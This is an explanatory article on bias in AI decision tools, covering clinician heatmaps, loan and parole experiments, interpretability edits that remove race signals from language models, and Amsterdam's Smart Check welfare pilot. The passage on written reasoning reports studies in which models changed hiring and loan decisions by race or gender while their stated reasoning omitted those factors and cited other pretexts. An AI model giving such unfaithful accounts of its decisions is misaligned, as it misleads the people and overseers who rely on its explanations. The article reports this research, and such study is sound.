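| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
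|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps may still provide a useful benefit, but they are unlikely to undo most of the harm caused by the biased model.

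One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians who saw the heatmaps still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not how, and each clinician saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

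Heatmaps have helped with other tasks. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the model's predictions alone. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check whether the highlighted spot contains a lesion. But the benefit isn't consistent. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which a model's predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

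### Do people want to see the explanation?

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not always read the explanations in detail, contrary to its initial assumption.

People may also have a financial reason to avoid learning that a model is biased. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When explanations revealed that the model penalized borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the model's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers'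 demographic details, which suggests that participants didn't want to know about the bias.

The result should concern banks, where staff often have a stake in how loans perform. If the explanation is on an optional screen, the loan officers with the most to gain from a biased model may be the least likely to open it.

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect against bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with a model's advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the model was fair or discriminatory.

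### Does it help to tell people about the bias directly?

A designer can put a measure of the bias on the screen so that readers don't have to infer it from a list of inputs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the public who decided whether to grant parole to people in fictional profiles. Everyone made some decisions unaided, some with a model's advice, and some with advice plus a chart of how biased the model was against one racial group and which inputs contributed.

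The researchers compared each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, and for men and women. The gaps were smallest with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. But people made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and a gap based on fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. The last row of the table shows the calculated average gap for people who treat everyone alike and are right 60% of the time.

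| Average accuracy gap, in percentage points | Unaided | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement in these two gaps. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the different numbers of decisions beforehand and found it was not significant, but the table suggests otherwise. They also generated the advice and the charts artificially, so the advice was right only half the time and the charts didn't describe a real model. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

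The evidence for simple warnings is stronger, though none of it yet comes from real hospitals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased, fictitious AI system. Warnings about possible errors made people less likely to adopt the system's bias.

### What could a developer do with the same explanations?

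These experiments tested people who make decisions one case at a time, not developers or auditors, who can compare thousands of explanations and change the model. In the loan example, a developer could learn little from a single bar of −12 for college, but could average that bar across the applicants from each college and compare the averages with each college's share of women students. If women's colleges averaged −12 and other colleges +2, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the model was using college as a proxy for sex.

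The New York team that predicted electrical failures found mistakes in its data in a similar way, but with interpretable models. With a black box, a developer should test a suspicious pattern on the model itself, for example by changing only the college on real applications and counting how many decisions change. If the college affects decisions, the developer can retrain the model without it and then compare error rates for men and women, since the model may use other inputs in its place.

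## Can researchers find and remove bias inside a language model?

If a language model treats groups differently, its developer could retrain it. A less expensive option is to use software that reads the model's internal calculations as it runs and changes the part that represents race or sex. In tests on résumés, this nearly eliminated gaps between groups that remained after the model was told to avoid bias. Similar edits have been much less reliable on medical notes.

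### A direction that tracks race

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's internal state for a token is a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,048 numbers. If résumés with typically Black names tend to produce points in one region and those with typically white names in another, the *direction* from one group's average point to the other's tracks race.

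Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, replace each state's position along that direction with a fixed neutral value:

new state = old state − (position − neutral value) × direction

The direction is a list of numbers scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To find a state's position along it, the software multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups' average positions.

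Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 7) for one group and (1, 3) for the other. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average positions along this direction are 8 and 3, and the neutral value is halfway between them, at 5.5. One résumé produces the state (8, 4), at position 8. The edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (6.5, 2). The same résumé with a name from the other group produces (5, 0), at position 3, which the edit also changes to (6.5, 2). The rest of the model therefore receives the same state for both versions. Real pairs of résumés won't differ exactly along the direction, so some trace of race may remain.

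Karvonen and Marks made this edit for both race and sex, at every token and every layer. They also tried the simpler method of setting the position to zero, but Gemma 3 models then stopped giving valid answers. In the example, zero is well outside the model's normal range of 3 to 8.

### Hiring decisions before and after the edit

The researchers took real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the signals of race or sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

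They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. The gaps were about as large when the researchers deleted the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that those phrases did not cause them.

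The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in all four edited models, and usually below 1 point. The researchers measured the edit's side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 points |
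| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 points |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still chose the best-qualified candidates.

All four models are open, so anyone can edit them. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in one of the tests, but only the companies that run them can edit their internal states. An employer who rents such a model would have to rely on its developer to make the edits.

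The edit also worked on a proxy variable. The researchers replaced names with membership in an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had found the direction using names in a separate set of invented scenarios. Unlike the charts in the loan experiment with women's colleges, an edit inside the model doesn't depend on anyone noticing the proxy.

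### Written reasoning that leaves race out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it may not find the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased models for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with a second model, and found none. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male candidates. Changing the signal of race or sex reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning in those cases never mentioned either characteristic.

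In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search. Their program suggests possible influences on a decision, rewrites each application to strengthen or remove each one, and counts how many decisions change. It labels an influence unmentioned if it appears in the model's reasoning for at most 30% of the changed decisions.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, race and gender shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points without being mentioned in the models' reasoning. Across the three tasks, every unmentioned gender effect favored women and every unmentioned racial effect favored minorities. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that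 the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to object to it.

Some models mention characteristics such as race more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one concept related to race in 67.5% of its initial responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. But a mention doesn't prove that the characteristic influenced the decision, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. A better test is to change the characteristic and rerun the model, though this can still miss some biases. When the researchers planted 40 hidden biases in Gemma 3 27B, their program caught 34.

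### Splitting the internal state into features

To find a direction for race, researchers must already know that they are looking for race. A *sparse autoencoder* can also reveal associations that nobody thought to test. It is a second network that rebuilds each internal state from a large set of *features*, each of which is a direction with its own strength:

state ≈ fixed starting point + (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

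There may be 16,000 features, but training pushes most of their strengths to zero for any given token, so only a few features describe each state. People or another language model then label a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

A feature's label depends on which passages the reader sees. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature that an earlier project had labeled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but that responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

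They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024. To find features related to race, they trained a simple model to predict patients' race from the features in their discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In both versions of Gemma 2, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African American" and to some conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to "incarceration", "cocaine" and gunshot wounds. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI.

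The researchers tested whether the feature affected answers by strengthening it while the Gemma models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. The prompt required each patient's race, a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and an explanation. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white identity changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. When the first feature was strengthened, the models usually labeled the patient as Black, as intended, but none of the explanations that followed mentioned race. One cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

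This is weaker evidence of bias against Black patients than it seems. The feature responds to jail and violence as well as to race, so strengthening it may have raised the predicted risk of belligerence directly. The comparison with white identity is also inexact, because the researchers had to use a feature from a different layer. A more direct test is to change only the patient's stated race.

### Switching the feature off

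Ahsan and Wallace next asked the models to invent short cases about patients with a given condition, 500 for each. They compared two remedies, telling the models to avoid stereotypes and switching off the Black-identity feature. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

| | No remedy | Instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
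| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then tried more realistic tasks. They added the patient's race to real hospital summaries and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in a set of written cases should get pain medication. Changing the stated race shifted the answers in all five combinations of task and model. The average shift would move a 50% chance of "yes" by about 4 to 12 percentage points. The shifts did not always disadvantage Black patients, and the smaller model favored them in the pain cases.

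Switching off features did little here. The researchers turned off every feature they had identified as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tests and narrowed slightly in two. Switching the features off in five layers instead of one didn't help. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four tests. In the cocaine test, however, it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

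Ahsan and Wallace suggest that models may represent race in a few features when the task is simple, but spread it across many features and mix it with clinical concepts when they read a real note. Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they edited every layer and calculated the direction to edit from the difference between groups rather than from labeled features. They also used larger models and a different task. Neither study tried both kinds of edit on the same task, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

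### Does an edit carry over to another task?

An employer or hospital can't test an edit on every prompt its staff will write, so the edit has to work on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested this in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, using two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models judged invented college applicants and job candidates whose names suggested their race.

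Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions, 500 for Gemma. They chose the set so that copying one applicant's values along those directions to another applicant would change the decision the same way as swapping their names. To remove the bias, they then gave every applicant the average values. These are Gemma's admission rates.

| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
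| After the edit | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from about 12 points to 5, but white applicants went from the most favored group to the least favored. Instructions worked less well. Telling Gemma not to discriminate increased the bias, and several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone.

The edit from the admissions task also cut the researchers' measure of bias in hiring by 63%. But it failed when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. Gemma's overall admission rate fell from 41% to 4%, so the racial gap narrowed mainly because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit was hardly better than replacing Gemma's whole internal state at that layer with an average. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring,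 and it didn't carry over to other settings.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and took their directions from invented scenarios to test whether those directions would work on real résumés. They did, which suggests that poor transfer isn't inevitable. An organization that edits a model should still test it again after changing a prompt, even if only the layout changed.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026, *Tracing the Latent Threads*) offer a possible reason why edits transfer poorly. They studied how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represented race in hospital notes. Some notes stated race directly, and others gave only indirect cues, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. Direct statements were linked mostly to internal units associated with racial terms, and indirect cues to units associated with countries and languages. The two sets of units overlapped only partly, and they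 differed between models. An edit based on one kind of cue could therefore miss the other.

The researchers also asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect cues. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the units linked to racial terms eliminated each model's most common error among the patients affected, while reversing the units linked to countries and languages left some of it. These results cover only patients whom the models had misclassified, so they don't show how many correct guesses the change would make wrong. The researchers also didn't test whether the change would make a diagnosis or treatment recommendation fairer.

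### Tests on newer models

Newer models may have different biases, so a developer can't assume that an old edit is still needed or will still work. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as résumé screeners. A 2023 OpenAI model favored white candidates by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favored Black candidates by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant racial gap.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found more persistent effects across 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the race, sex and disability status of two candidates and made it choose between them. *Post-training* is the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. On average, post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more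 often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to post-training. Across ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold and the disability penalty grew 2.5-fold. The models had hardly responded to qualifications before post-training, but the weight they gave them grew about 3.4- to 4.5-fold. The disability penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the weight on qualifications.

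The internal states showed a similar split. In Olmo 3 32B, post-training made labels for women and Black candidates push the final layer toward hiring and made a disability label push slightly against it. Wang and colleagues searched Olmo's public training data and found fewer safety examples supporting equal treatment of disabled people than supporting racial or gender equality. That could explain the difference, but the researchers didn't retrain the model on more balanced examples to check. An edit for race and sex alone, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, isn't designed to remove a disability penalty.

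A model can also make equal decisions across racial groups while still containing a racial signal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found such a signal in Gemma 3 12B. Amplifying it could reverse mortgage decisions, though newer sparse autoencoders showed no feature for race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing an internal direction for expertise altered hiring rates, but the rates didn't differ significantly between demographic groups. An association inside a model is therefore a reason to test the model's decisions, but it doesn't prove that they are unfair.

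Editing language models for medical use is still experimental. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a method for clinical text that reduced errors caused by misleading cues but did not eliminate them. The paper recommends further validation before any clinical use.

### When removing race is wrong in medicine

Even an edit that completely removes race from a model's estimates can harm patients if race helps predict a disease. Suppose a condition affects 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, and a clinic tests anyone whose estimated risk is above 5%. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both groups and the model has no other useful information, removing race gives everyone an estimate of 4%. The clinic then tests nobody and misses every Black patient with the condition.

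Ahsan and Wallace therefore wanted to remove race's influence on the models only where it was irrelevant. If a doctor asks whether a patient's notes contain evidence of fibroids, for example, the higher rate of fibroids among Black women is not evidence about this patient. A patient's race is also no reason to withhold pain medication after surgery. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that a model's knowledge of race isn't harmful in itself, and that bias comes from how the model uses it.

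Invented cases need a different standard. If a medical school uses them for teaching, the share of Black patients should probably resemble the share among real patients with the condition. Ahsan and Wallace counted any reduction as an improvement without comparing the results with that real share, so 46% isn't necessarily better than 64%.

Sometimes a hospital can avoid the choice by measuring something more informative than race, as with the second blood test for kidney function. Otherwise, it could apply an edit only to tasks where race should have no effect. This is difficult with the feature that Ahsan and Wallace found, because it responds to high blood pressure in pregnancy as well as to Black identity and "incarceration". Switching the feature off to remove a stereotype could also remove information that a doctor needs.

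## What happened when Amsterdam used both an interpretable model and rebalanced data?

Amsterdam tried two remedies for bias together on people applying for welfare benefits. Most experiments on biased models test one remedy at a time, often on old records and without affecting real decisions. The city built Smart Check, an interpretable model that selected applications to investigate. An early version treated migrants worse, so the city reweighted the training data. The gap between migrants and other applicants nearly disappeared in tests, but new gaps appeared when the city used the model on live applications in 2023.

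Amsterdam had reason to be careful after a scandal over a national algorithm for spotting fraud in child care benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. According to one official's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so investigators would look into fewer people but find errors more often.

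### Adding up 15 curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the type of model that Wang and colleagues tested on defendants in Kentucky. It has a curve for each input, which the algorithm builds gradually from many small decision trees. To score an applicant, the model adds up the points from the curves and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−total))

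The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. This example uses an invented applicant and invented points, and leaves out any terms for pairs of inputs.

| | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0.0 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | +0.2 |
| Assets | €3,000 | −0.3 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.5 |
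| The other 12 inputs | | −0.1 |
| Total | | +0.3 |

A total of 0.3 gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the applicant had two addresses and the curve gave +0.1 for that, the score would be 0.48 and the model would not flag it. Anyone can see that the number of addresses made the difference, but the curve doesn't show whether migrants tend to have more addresses on file.

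The city excluded sex, nationality and age from the inputs, and left out postal codes because they could act as proxies. An earlier version used age, but the city dropped age and several other inputs after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

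### Training on people whom caseworkers already suspected

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective interpretation.

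In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first model's results by nationality, with "worth investigating" as the positive outcome.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
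| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

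The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organizations do before adopting a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The model may have learned its bias from the caseworkers. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker suspicions, investigators would find fewer problems among those applicants, and a model trained on the results would learn that Dutch applicants were safer. The judge who detained people on hunches distorted the bail records in a similar way. The figures in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, which fits this explanation. But a real difference in errors or harsher judgments of non-Dutch applicants would produce the same pattern.

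### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalize the second row of the table, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so they should be equally common in every group. It decided against equalizing the last row, which it saw as measuring efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

The chosen measure is practical because the city can calculate it by checking only the people it flags. But it is more lenient than the false positive rate if a smaller proportion of one group is not worth investigating. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

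### Reweighting by nationality and outcome

To narrow the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other cases. These invented weights follow the same pattern, but the city's exact weights may have differed.

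| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the share was 50% for both groups, so inputs that only reveal nationality are less useful to the model. The model doesn't require a person's nationality as an input to score them.

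The reweighting did not make the training data more representative of ordinary applicants, since about half of the weighted cases are still worth investigating.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and that gap remained.

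Some other gaps grew, including the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Under the theorem behind the COMPAS dispute, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure when base rates differ, but a change can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it calls trade-offs like Amsterdam's mathematically guaranteed.

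The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include parenthood.

### The live pilot

The pilot probably ran from April to August 2023, since the city gives those dates in an account it wrote afterwards on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. *Researchworthiness*, in the national Algorithm Register, gives April to July, but it describes the pilot as still under way, so those may be planned dates. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had set March as the starting date.

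The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch applicant than a non-Dutch one. Both gaps had reversed since the first test and now matched the direction of the caseworkers' bias.

Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed from the old process. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

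The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. If the city investigates more people and the share of unnecessary investigations stays the same, the number of unnecessary investigations must rise. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures, so Lighthouse's less favorable account is easier to check.

The training data probably explain the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of live applications are. If nothing else differs, an application that scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. This estimate is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share with real problems. Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold too low and says the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number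 of flags but would not necessarily have closed the gaps between groups.

### Why did the gaps reverse?

The correction may have suited the old applications but not the new ones. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 4 percentage points more non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones in 2021, and reweighting removed that gap. If the original gap would have been only 1 point among 2023 applicants, the same 4-point correction would leave a gap of 3 points against Dutch applicants. The city had tested the correction only on earlier data, so it couldn't have seen this problem.

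The labels may also have misled the city, because its employees decided which flags were wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 in each group have real problems. If employees are quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch applicant's file, they might approve 70 of the non-Dutch flags and 60 of the Dutch ones. The records would then show 40 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and 30 wrongly flagged non-Dutch ones, so the employees' bias against non-Dutch applicants would make the model look biased against Dutch applicants. This could also help explain why the caseworkers' own figures showed a bias against Dutch nationals.

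Chance may account for the gap between men and women. If the pilot included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 3 points. At 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 4.4 points, slightly more than its margin of error. So the city reasonably called the bias analysis inconclusive, at least for sex. Lighthouse Reports describes the nationality gap as substantial, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

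Because the model was tuned to one measure and one characteristic, gaps on other measures or between other groups could still change. Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. Testing more groups would help only up to a point, because each narrower group contains fewer people.

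These causes could all have acted at once, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed. The experiments with flipped labels and merged hospital records showed that adding data can fail for similar reasons, but those researchers could change one thing at a time.

### What readability and openness made possible

Because the model was interpretable, journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how each characteristic affected the score. The Participation Council needed only a list of the inputs to advise on which to drop, and a city could also publish that list for a black-box model.

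None of this exposed the main problem. The city and the journalists found the gaps by counting correct and incorrect flags in each group, which works for any model. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Amsterdam gave journalists the models and documents for the outside audit described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

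Under this arrangement, the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists couldn't test de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

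The pilot also lacked a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, whereas the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register may explain the difference, because it describes an employee who checked each flag before any full investigation and other staff who could refer applications the model had not flagged. An employee who knows the model's result cannot check it independently, although the city trained staff not to rely on the model too much.

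### Back to the caseworkers

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

Some of the team had wanted another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was returning to a process with its own biases, which is a fair criticism given the city's findings about its caseworkers. De Zwart, one of the project's critics, asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

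In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. From random checks, the city can learn how often people have problems when nobody suspects them, which it could not learn from the records behind Smart Check. The checks would inconvenience some people who had given no cause for suspicion, but they could help the city measure its caseworkers' bias. The city had also promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
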